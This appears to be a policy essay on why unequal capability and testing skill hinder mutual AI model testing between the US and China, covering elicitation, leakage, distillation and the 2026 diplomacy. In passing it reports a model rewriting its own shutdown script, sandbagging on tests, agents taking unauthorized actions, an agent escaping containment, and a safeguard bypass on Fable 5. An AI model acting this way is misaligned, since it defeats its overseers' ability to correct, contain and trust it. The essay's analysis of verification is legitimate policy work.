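# Unequal AI Capability and Testing Skill as Obstacles to Mutual AI Testing Between Rival States

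## How differences in capability and testing skill make mutual testing unequal

In mutual AI testing, two rival states let each other test their AI models to check that both are keeping to an agreed limit. The idea borrows from arms control, where inspectors from one country visit the missile bases or chemical plants of another. People usually have the United States and China in mind. These two countries make the world's most powerful models, and observers see China as slightly behind at the cutting edge, according to Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

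That difference causes trouble for the whole idea. Call the state with the more capable models and the better testing methods the leading state, and its less advanced rival the trailing state. If each gets the same access to the other's models, the leading state exposes more and picks up less that it didn't already know. The trailing state, meanwhile, may not be skilled enough to get a reliable answer out of the access it has won. (The two advantages need not go together. A country could train mediocre models and be very good at testing them. But the people who build the strongest models spend much of their time finding out what those models can do, so a lead in one probably brings a lead in the other.)

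### Why anyone would need to test

Some limits that states could place on AI can be checked without testing a model. If the limit is on the number of chips in a data center, an inspector can count the chips or measure how much electricity the building draws. A limit on what a model can do is harder to check. Suppose two states agree that neither will deploy a model that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The model is a file of numbers, called weights, and nobody can yet reliably tell from those numbers whether it has that ability. Knowing how the developers trained it isn't enough to tell either. The dependable way to find out is to give the model access to a practice network and try to make it break in.

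Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. A tester can word the task better, give the model tools such as a program for running code, or write software that splits a long task into steps and feeds the model's mistakes back to it. They can also train the model further on examples of the task, or let it try again. Extra attempts alone can change the result. If a model solves a task on one attempt in ten, a tester who allows a single attempt will probably record a failure. A tester who allows the same model ten independent attempts at the same task, and counts any success as a pass, will record a pass about 65% of the time, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

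A test score is a lower bound on a model's capability. Luck aside, a tester can't get a higher score than the best possible elicitation would produce, but the score can be much lower, and the tester can't tell by how much. A score above the agreed limit therefore shows that the model is in breach, while a score below it shows only that this tester didn't find a breach.

The elicitation gap is the difference between what two testers can get the same model to do. The capability gap is the difference between the best models of two states. People often express it as the number of months the trailing state needs to match what the leading state already has. Measurement is needed to establish how large either gap is and whether it lasts, and there is some dispute about both.

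Testers can have two main grades of access to a model. With query access, they can send it inputs and read its outputs, much as a paying customer does, while the model stays on its owner's machines. With weight access, they possess or directly use the model's weights, so they can retrain it, remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and study its inner workings. This lets them elicit the model's capabilities much more effectively. It also makes it harder for the owner to cheat by training the model to do badly on anything that resembles a test. However, a state that possesses the weights can also run the model for any purpose.

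### What each side gains and what it gives away

The purpose of mutual access (each state letting the other test its models) is assurance, or justified confidence that the other side is keeping to the limit. But each side also learns what the other's models can do, how well they do it, and where they fail. Each may also learn how the other tests. Anything a test reveals beyond whether the limit was kept is leakage, and the leakage is very unequal between the two sides.

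When the leading state's testers examine the trailing state's best model, they mostly see abilities that their own country's models already have, so there is little to copy. Several Chinese developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so American testers need no agreement to test those models. Mutual testing would mainly add intelligence about unreleased models, which has some value. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials argue AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. If talks do that, direct testing would presumably reveal more. But this knowledge about a rival doesn't help the leading state build better AI.

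The trailing state's testers see capabilities that their own country doesn't yet have. Learning that something is possible helps a laboratory decide how to use its chips. The outputs are also useful for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Lim and Kok reported that on September 8, 2026, three US government agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to distill American models. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless.

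Whoever is right about that, distillation needs only query access, the weaker grade. A proper test would give a rival more than a customer gets, because testers who want to know what a model can do need a version that doesn't refuse, and would often want to see it before release. A bounded test might yield far fewer outputs than a copying campaign requires, but Washington would understandably still hesitate. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that keeping American laboratories' technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On that view, anything that shortens the lead reduces American security.

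Then there are the methods. Here a lot depends on where the testing happens. If testers send their queries to a model on its owner's servers, the owner can record every prompt, every tool the testers used and every retry. The leading state's testers would in effect be giving their rival a lesson. They could avoid this by taking the weights home and working in private, but then, on equal terms, the trailing state gets to take the leading state's weights home too. Under query access the leading state gives away its methods, and under weight access it gives away its models. The trailing state runs the same risks with less at stake, since its methods are weaker and its rival already has a better model. (It has a worry of its own, which is that testing would show exactly where it is weak.)

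States have reason to guard their testing methods because those methods can also make models more capable outside tests. Suppose a team finds a way of prompting a model and equipping it with tools that raises its score on hacking exercises from 40% to 60%. The same technique will most likely make the model better at real hacking. A state that watches its rival test can then get more out of every model it owns without training a new one.

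The leading state reveals more secrets in mutual testing, but its better testers also give it more trustworthy results. It needs those results less than the trailing state does. If the limit sits near the edge of what the world's best models can do, a state some months behind probably can't break it yet, so a clean result mostly confirms what the leading state had already guessed. The trailing state faces a rival that could plausibly be over the limit now, but its weaker testers make assurance harder to get.

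### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, two states agree not to deploy any model that can pass more than 50% of a certain set of hacking tasks. Both then test a model that passes 60% of them under the best elicitation available. The leading state's testers get the model to pass 60% and see that it exceeds the limit. The trailing state's testers, using the same model and tasks, get it to pass only 40%, so they wrongly clear it and cannot tell from their results that they have made a mistake.

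A larger test would not correct the trailing state's error, which comes from its testing methods rather than its sample size. With 100 tasks, a score of 40% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so a careful analyst would place the model between 30% and 50%. With 1,000 tasks, the margin shrinks to about three points, which makes the trailing state more confident in a false range of 37% to 43%.

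It matters whose model this is. Suppose it belongs to the leading state. That government knows, or could easily find out, that it has broken the agreement, and it can now show the world a clean result from its rival. The trailing state had exactly the access it was promised, but if its officials are sensible, they will suspect that their testers are missing something. They will then discount every clean result, and the agreement will no longer give them any assurance.

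Now suppose the model belongs to the trailing state. Its engineers get 40% and believe they are complying, but the leading state's testers announce 60%. To the trailing state, this looks like an accusation from a competitor that would benefit from slowing it down. The natural way to settle the dispute is to share the test runs, but those reveal how the testers got 60%. Once the trailing state's engineers have seen the runs, they can get 60% too, so by proving the breach, the leading state has taught its rival to use the ability that the limit was meant to keep out of use.

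The trailing state can't reliably correct for its own weakness, because it can't work out from its own tests how far its scores fall short. If it knew that its testers always reach two-thirds of the best possible score, it could raise the alarm at 33% instead of 50%, and it would catch this model. But it would need a better tester to compare itself with, and the fraction would probably differ from one model to the next. If it guesses, it may correct too little and miss a model that is over the limit, or correct too much and accuse a rival falsely. For example, if it sets the alarm at 25%, a rival's model with a true score of 40%, well within the limit, will score about 27% in its tests and set off a false accusation.

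Training the trailing state's testers until they also reach 60% would fix the underlying problem, but it would mean handing over the methods. Any design for mutual testing has to deal with this tradeoff.

### Where the talks between the United States and China stand

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have announced no agreement to test each other's models. Three meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping this year have produced an agreement to talk about AI, a channel for warnings, and a statement about military decisions.

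The presidents met in Beijing in May, and press accounts of the meeting differ slightly. Chow wrote that the two countries agreed to launch a new round of talks on AI safety. Lim and Kok wrote that the leaders discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. Stan (2026) had a blunter headline, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. A fair summary of all three is that nothing was signed.

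US–China talks on AI became more formal on September 20, when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and told reporters that the US had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (quoted in Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Xi made a state visit to Washington within days. The White House then announced a bilateral channel for reporting incidents and a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, with its next exchange due by November. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same two measures from the Chinese side, using the term "AI".

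Neither item involves inspection. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would call for using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that a notification system doesn't require the two sides to establish strategic trust first, only to acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities. This requires much less of them than testing does, since each state would still decide for itself what to report. American officials were already setting limits. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

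The two governments have come closest to the subject in a speech Bessent gave in New York on November 10. He expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would share knowledge of testing without giving either state access to the other's models or any assurance in return, and the leading state has more of that knowledge to share. How much it would share is unclear, because "best practices" could mean detailed elicitation techniques but could just as well mean general advice about when to test and who should sign off.

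Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. AsiaOne reported that Bessent said the next day the two had agreed no major military operation should be launched without human involvement. Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), was more general, saying that Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Neither Bessent's remarks nor the Chinese account mentioned exchanging testing practices or whether the new dialogue had held its November session.

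Model testing could do little to verify the Shenzhen pledge in any case, because the pledge concerns how an army uses a model, not what the model can do. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) and AsiaOne reported that the presidents expect to meet a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

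## The case against mutual access: the leading state loses more than it learns

The American case against mutual access has to be pieced together, because the people most likely to make it have been writing about chips, stolen technology, and whether to negotiate with Beijing at all. Three documents from mid-2026 come closest. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote one. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, published another. The third is by Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council. None of the three discusses an exchange in which China and the United States test each other's models, but the arguments in each pretty clearly imply opposition to one.

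### What a lead is worth

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States and its allies are 12 to 24 months ahead of China and pulling away. In the second, Chinese developers trail by only a few months. Anthropic wants the first for several reasons. Powerful AI could let an authoritarian government carry out surveillance and repression without large numbers of people. It could also shift the military balance quickly, since a government can field a new software capability in weeks. A close race would push companies and governments on both sides to skip safety work. A big lead would also give Washington more influence over how China handles AI safety.

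Anthropic's main example is Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities. In April 2026, the company gave it only to selected partners. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it and could have attacked American infrastructure with it.

The paper doesn't mention mutual testing, but it recommends restricting Chinese access to American models, along with tighter chip controls and action against distillation. That is hard to reconcile with inviting Chinese government testers in. On Anthropic's premises, the harm from a test is the amount of time it takes off the American lead. The company puts that lead at "at least several months", so there isn't much to spare.

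Anthropic's argument depends on how much of its lead a state would lose by allowing a test, and Anthropic gives no figure. A government that cared a great deal about its lead might accept two weeks of supervised queries in return for good information about a rival if they shortened the lead by a day, but not if they shortened it by three months. The point about close races can also support testing, because companies rush partly out of fear of what a rival is about to deploy, and a trustworthy test could show that the fear is misplaced. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict, which is a reason to check its numbers, though not to dismiss its argument. It also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and thinks they will go best while the United States is far ahead.

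### Who would keep the bargain

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that a treaty would bind the United States but not China. The rule of law, they say, would hold the US government to an agreement it had signed. In China the Communist Party decides whether anyone has to comply, and they expect it to decide against. China is also behind in both models and chips, so in their view it gains from anything that slows everyone else down while it carries on.

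They reject verification too, though in general terms and without considering capability tests. A model can write a legal brief in the morning and draft a phishing campaign at noon, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. "Proprietary technological models make effective verification impossible," they conclude. (The authors disclose that an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the part of the paper that contains the point about inventories.)

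That point is correct, but it is an objection to counting things, and it is why people propose testing. Their history doesn't quite support them either. They cite Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War, but by their own account the other powers knew about those breaches and lacked the will to respond, so better inspectors wouldn't have helped.

Their argument about cheating is much harder to answer, and it is stronger when applied to testing. Suppose both governments agree to present their most capable model. American companies would probably comply, because their lawyers would insist on it and because an employee who knew about a hidden model could go to Congress or the press. A Chinese laboratory acting on instructions could present its second-best model. American testers could test that model properly and still be unlikely to detect the switch from its outputs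 alone. The United States would then have revealed its most capable model in exchange for misleading results from a weaker Chinese one. Dodge and Hochberg don't make this argument explicitly, but it follows from what they say.

They also write that under past treaties, the United States learned less about the weapons the treaties covered, while a rival willing to cheat went on learning. If the same happened with AI, a country that actually stopped building models above some limit would slowly lose its understanding of what such models can do and some of its ability to test for them, so the leading state could lose its advantage in elicitation by complying.

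The record of US–China agreements gives their pessimism some support. In the September 2026 essay *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, former US diplomat Kimmel discusses the two governments' 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets through hacking for commercial advantage. He calls it short-lived and unenforceable, partly because it depended on intent and neither side trusted the other to judge that. A limit on measured capability would at least avoid arguments about intent. Kimmel is less pessimistic than Dodge and Hochberg, and concludes that the critics make fair points but careful cooperation on safety is still worth trying.

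### Talking while tightening

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the Beijing summit in May, McGuire accepts more of the case for talking. He says that both countries would suffer if a terrorist group used AI to build a biological weapon, and that dealing with such risks will eventually take cooperation. But he puts China eight months behind, and he believes its government sees safety talks mainly as a way to get technology that would close the gap. He would limit talks to safety and meanwhile tighten export controls until the American lead reaches 18 or 24 months. He considers the two policies compatible because he thinks Beijing will accept real limits only once it believes it can't catch up and has reason to fear American models.

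Much of McGuire's evidence about Chinese motives comes from one meeting, the two governments' first AI dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024. He recalls that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss shared dangers, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives a similar account and advises Washington to refuse any bargain of "chips for safety". Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* instead reports that generalists from the diplomatic service and the National Security Council staffed the American side, and that neither government had a body with both the skill to evaluate advanced models and authority over them. One meeting under an earlier administration is also thin evidence of what Beijing would agree to now. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into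 the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that specialists are split over whether talks require tighter or looser chip controls.

McGuire writes that any agreement China made today "would be impossible to verify", but he does not explain why or mention tests. Yet he also predicts that if the American lead were wide enough, Beijing would comply for fear that superior American AI would catch it cheating. The United States would then be relying on national technical means, the arms controllers' term for a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence methods, which work without the rival's help. A leading state that could check compliance this way would not need to open its own AI systems to the rival, which may be the best reason in any of the three documents for refusing mutual access.

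McGuire doesn't explain how a better model would find a secret one on a closed Chinese network. He also doesn't say how China would verify the "modest constraints" on American capabilities that he thinks might tempt it into a deal. This second omission is strange, since he reports that Chinese military strategists already see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages.

### How Washington already guards its models and its tests

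American policy in 2026 has moved much closer to these writers' position. It treats the strongest models as sensitive technology and at least the hacking tests as secret.

The secrecy about tests comes from an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It requires several agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and defends secret networks, decides which models cross it. Developers can volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out compulsory licensing.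 Defense One (2026) reported in August that the NSA was helping to carry out the order.

The Asia Society paper attributes the secrecy to the worry that a public threshold could reveal something about how the United States attacks and defends networks. That worry makes sense, because a list of the hacking tasks a government considers dangerous also hints at where it thinks it is weak. Another problem is that developers could train their models on published tasks.

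The government has been guarded even about the parts it didn't have to classify. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), officials announced on August 3 that the voluntary framework was complete but wouldn't say what was in it. They still hadn't published it by mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) listed as an open question whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. According to the Asia Society, administration officials also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing office, in June to pause publication of its evaluations. CAISI's parent agency, NIST (2026), wrote in May that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, and that CAISI's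 agreements with them allow testing in classified settings.

Two states can't agree on a shared limit on hacking ability if one of them refuses to describe that limit. Washington could show Beijing its benchmark, but it would lose whatever the secrecy was protecting. If each side instead tested against its own secret benchmark, it would learn almost nothing from the other's passing result. The two could also write a new set of tasks that neither minds revealing, but that set would probably leave out the tasks that worry each government most.

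The government acted more abruptly on the models themselves. On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5, for the public, had heavy safeguards, and Mythos 5, for a small group of partners doing defensive security work, had fewer. Three days later the government issued an export-control order barring every foreign national from using either. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

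Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the Commerce Department departed from its earlier position by treating queries sent to a model over the internet as exports. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software isn't an export if no technology or source code changes hands. If the new reading stands, a Chinese official who sends prompts to a controlled American model is receiving an export, even though the weights aren't transferred, so even query access would need a license. One of Anthropic's customers has sued, arguing among other things that the department exceeded its powers. The law isn't the main obstacle, since a president who wanted a testing agreement could presumably have the licenses issued, but the order shows how the government now thinks about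 access.

A dispute about a test set off the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Amazon researchers got around some of Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government treated this as a national security matter. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models and found that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the comparison is sensible. The company and the American government both had access to the model and the report, yet they took more than two weeks to settle what one result meant. Rival governments would have less evidence to examine and less reason to believe each other.

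Washington then partly backed down. On June 26 it exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the restrictions on Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 returned only for a set of government-approved US organizations while Anthropic continued negotiating over everyone else. *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes the outcome as de facto licensing, and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, considers the framework voluntary "in name only".

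Allies of the United States lost access too. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered cyber defenders in partner countries. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, so the governments of close allies already test American models. As written, the order shut out the British testers along with everyone else. If Washington was willing to do that to Britain over one reported bypass, it is hard to imagine American officials giving their Chinese counterparts a version of Mythos with no safeguards.

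Other measures point the same way. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that the president had told agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries. On November 15, five days after Bessent's speech about exchanging testing practices with China, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule against using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on advanced American chips. Anthropic and McGuire had both wanted that loophole closed. McGuire had also recommended more or less this combination of talking about safety and tightening controls.

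### Parallel testing

States can cooperate on AI testing without giving each other access to their models. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by the Brookings Institution, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that each country test its own models and tell the other how it does so. They call this approach "parallel", a word they take from Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment. Neither side would adopt a test or hold back a model in return for the other doing the same. Government experts would meet regularly to compare how they look for dangerous abilities before release and reduce the risks they find. The risks on the proposal's short list are hacking, weapons of mass destruction, and unreliable output that could damage critical infrastructure.

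MacCarthy and Schonander's template is the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi each affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government already thought this was wise for its own reasons, so neither made a concession. They also want to keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda. They mean access for cyber defense, which Anthropic had already refused to a Chinese think tank, but the same politics would apply to access for testing.

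This has obvious attractions for the leading state, which exposes none of its models. Nobody has made a promise that could be broken, so Dodge and Hochberg's complaint about one-sided compliance largely does not apply.

It provides no assurance about models that the rival keeps secret. Whether that matters depends on why a state would hold a model back. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state gives up 5 units of advantage by holding back a dangerous model but avoids 8 units of harm that the model might do if terrorists got hold of it. The state will hold the model back regardless of what its rival does. If the rival is in the same position, it will do the same, and neither state needs to check the other.

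Now suppose holding back spares the state only 3 units of harm, but each state gains 6 when the other holds back. If both hold back, each ends up 4 units better off than if neither did (3 + 6 − 5). But a state that secretly deploys its model while its rival holds back ends up 6 units better off and leaves the rival 2 worse off, so each has a reason to cheat. Parallel testing can't help here, because the state that cheats can go to every meeting, describe its testing methods truthfully, and never mention the model.

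Keeping bioweapons advice from terrorists looks like the first case, while a government's hackers using a model against its rival looks like the second. Mythos was alarming because it had this second kind of capability.

Open-weight models reduce the problem for the United States because its testers can download them. MacCarthy and Schonander describe China's models as almost all open source. Anthropic, writing two months earlier, thought Chinese laboratories were starting to keep their best models private. If Anthropic is right, American testers will have less access to the most advanced Chinese models each year. Chinese testers cannot download the leading American models, whose developers keep the weights private.

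The classified benchmark would also limit an exchange of practices. Hacking comes first on MacCarthy and Schonander's list, but Washington has made its hacking tests secret, so American officials could probably offer only general advice about it. The Asia Society paper suggests that biological and nuclear risks may be an easier place to start, because neither country wants such knowledge to spread to third parties. Kimmel's informal poll of 13 experts (seven former US officials and six people involved in unofficial AI safety talks) also ranked weapons of mass destruction among the best topics for official talks, based on feasibility and importance combined. Even on these topics, each government would need a body to conduct the exchange, and the Asia Society paper finds that neither has given a single body both the skill to evaluate advanced models and the authority to act on the results.

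MacCarthy and Schonander would leave red lines and limits on release until regular contact has built some trust, and they don't claim to have solved verification. As a first step, their proposal is sensible and requires little, and it fails only if someone offers it as a substitute for verification.

### Waiting for parity

The other way to avoid mutual access for now is to put it off until the two sides are closer. China Books Review's *Before parity*, an essay from April 2026, treats China as today's counterpart of the Soviet Union in the early nuclear age, and argues that credible talks on governing AI won't be possible until Beijing has comparable capabilities. Until then it recommends modest principles. When a model goes well beyond the state of the art, for instance, defenders should get time to catch up, and China should promise the same if it ever takes the lead. (It would also offer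 some Chinese firms tightly controlled access to Mythos.)

The unequal exchange supports the case for waiting until the two states' models are about equally good. Each state would then have about as much to lose as the other from showing its models, and neither could copy much that it couldn't build itself. The trailing state's testers would probably have caught up by then too.

This puts the essay at odds with McGuire and Anthropic, who expect the best results from the largest possible lead. McGuire thinks a China that is far behind will be frightened into a deal. But in Kimmel's reading of China's nuclear policy, Beijing appears to be racing toward parity rather than negotiating from behind, and Kimmel expects it to treat AI the same way. McGuire's account of how Chinese strategists view arms control fits Kimmel's prediction better than his own. If the essay is right that talks need parity,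 serious talks would never become possible under current American policy, which aims to prevent parity.

Even a government that sincerely meant to wait for parity would need a way to know when its rival had reached it. McGuire's eight months and Anthropic's "at least several months" are estimates, and Anthropic admits that such estimates are uncertain. Unreleased models are the hardest to judge, and a state about to catch up has good reason to hide them if it expects tighter controls in response. The most direct way to find out whether a rival has reached parity is to test its best models, so a government that postponed testing until then would have trouble telling when to begin.

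Nuclear history doesn't really support waiting either. In 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground. McGuire credits these agreements to the fear the crisis caused. By the usual estimates, the United States then had more than six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. It still had about three times as many in 1968, when both signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty to stop more countries from getting the bomb. The Soviet stockpile didn't catch up until the late 1970s.

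A defender of the essay could answer that "comparable" doesn't have to mean equal. By 1963 the Soviet Union could already destroy American cities, and perhaps that was comparable enough. On this reading, Beijing needs only one model in the same class as Mythos. The essay reports that Anthropic's founder expected Chinese developers to build one within six to twelve months, between October 2026 and April 2027. They could already have one without anyone in Washington knowing.

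The two treaties are also weaker evidence for mutual testing than they appear, because neither required one superpower to open its weapons to the other. Each superpower could detect the other's atmospheric explosions with its own instruments. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests largely because the superpowers couldn't agree on inspections. The 1968 treaty required inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons.

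## The trailing state's case: assurance needs access, and openness exposes weakness

Chinese officials have to rely on others to tell them what the strongest American models can do. Anthropic tests its own models and publishes some of the results. American agencies also test them but keep much of what they find secret. Britain's AI Security Institute tests them too, but Britain is an American ally. A Chinese official who wants to know whether one of these models could break into China's power grid would have to trust the developer, the American government, or an American ally, because no other tester has proper access.

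A trailing state wants access to its rival's models, and Chinese scholars have argued that safety claims mean little without such access. The trailing state also has reasons to keep the rival away from its own models, an argument Chinese officials developed long ago about nuclear weapons. Making both arguments is awkward because the state is asking to inspect its rival while refusing inspection itself.

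### The request for Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public and shared it through Project Glasswing, which helps selected organizations secure their systems against the attacks Mythos makes possible. By July, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, the program had grown to 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. A Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) notes that the company had already blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025, citing American national security.

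MacCarthy and Schonander discuss Chinese access as a matter of cyber defense, so the request is weak evidence that anyone in Beijing wanted verification. But a defender and a tester would need nearly the same access. To find out whether Mythos can break into a Chinese bank, someone has to have it attack the bank's software. If it succeeds, the bank learns what to fix and the tester learns how dangerous the model is. The tester also gains a working attack, which may work on an American bank that runs the same software. A weapons inspector can count a rival's missiles without gaining the ability to fire them, but inspecting a hacking model is much harder to separate from using it, at least when the tester chooses the targets.

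Washington therefore tends to see a Chinese request for access as a request for a weapon. MacCarthy and Schonander quote the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who calls the idea "politically radioactive". Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports that an American official said in June that Anthropic's model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. In Seth's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026), Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, likewise says the brief curbs on foreign access were meant to keep infrastructure safe.

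Chinese officials, for their part, privately worry that the United States could turn Mythos into an offensive cyber weapon, according to *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026). They can't measure the danger, and Glasswing gives them only partial protection. When a member patches a widely used program, Chinese users benefit too, but software used only in China gets no such help.

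### Assessments that Beijing cannot check

Dong Ting, of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes the general case for access in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026). Dong points out that an American company makes Mythos and that mostly American institutions wrote the standards for classing it as dangerous. When someone certifies the model as safe to release, outsiders can't easily tell whether the developer alone assessed it. Some institutions then get full access and others get none, and Dong thinks this division follows geopolitical camps more closely than safety records. A term like "frontier threshold" can describe a real risk and also justify shutting out a competitor, so it's hard to tell from Beijing which purpose it serves.

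American practice supports Dong's argument. According to Asia Society, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons has been assessing Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment since April 2024. The government's new hacking benchmark is also classified. There are sensible reasons for the secrecy in both cases, but Chinese officials can't be reassured by results they can't see.

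Even a published result depends heavily on the tester's access to the model. In November, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script for shutting it down. The model did so 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A tester with access only to the filtered version would have measured less than a third of the unfiltered rate. Chinese testers have no authorized way to switch off the filters on an American model.

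Dong makes American testing sound more self-serving than it is. Dong's own opening example is a British report from August that described 19 unauthorized actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models, and testers who existed to protect American companies wouldn't have published it.

Chinese officials have asked for less than the scholars, at least in public. On August 30, Yuyuantantian, a social media account tied to the state broadcaster CCTV, said that before "substantive" talks the United States had to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. Bloomberg notes that Beijing often uses the account to signal official thinking. Washington could meet that demand without showing anyone a model. A few days later, Xiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Beijing had yet to set out a clear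 public agenda for the dialogue. Xiao, deputy director of CISS, suggests a joint working group to compare testing methods and expectations for testing before release. This would suit a trailing state, because access helps testers much less if they don't know how to use it.

Dong also proposes testing without access to the weights. Independent testers would run repeatable checks, using cryptography to keep the weights and trade secrets hidden. In one version, the developer publishes a short code computed from the model's weights, and changing any weight would change the code. After the test, the developer supplies a mathematical proof that the model matching that code gave the recorded answers, without revealing anything else about the weights.

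A developer then couldn't secretly swap in a weaker model partway through the test. But it could still submit its second-best model from the start, and the testers would still see answers that a rival could use for distillation.

Over the summer, Americans became more worried about copying. Xiao writes that when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its open-weight model Kimi K3, Silicon Valley was shocked at how close it came to the best American models. People in Washington argued over whether Chinese companies had come that close by distilling American models, and Bessent suggested sanctions. China's commerce ministry called such proposals double standards and "AI hegemonism".

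Refusing a formal test doesn't stop copying, though. MacCarthy reports that Chinese researchers and company experts commonly use American models through overseas proxies, and that Chinese authorities have quietly tolerated this. Anyone in China can already try to copy a public American model this way, and a few thousand supervised test queries would add little. Copying is a much stronger objection to testing a model like Mythos, which proxies presumably can't reach. But China also most needs to test that kind of model, so the arguments for and against access are both strongest for the same few models.

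### Open models on one side only

American testers can already download the weights of the models that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish. They can test these models on their own machines without the United States revealing any secrets in return, which is the risk that makes mutual access so unattractive to a leading state. Chinese testers mostly reach American models through a filtered service, against the provider's rules, and the provider can record every prompt.

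This openness has given Americans practical help as well as test results. Xiao describes an incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An open-source model from Z.ai helped contain it.

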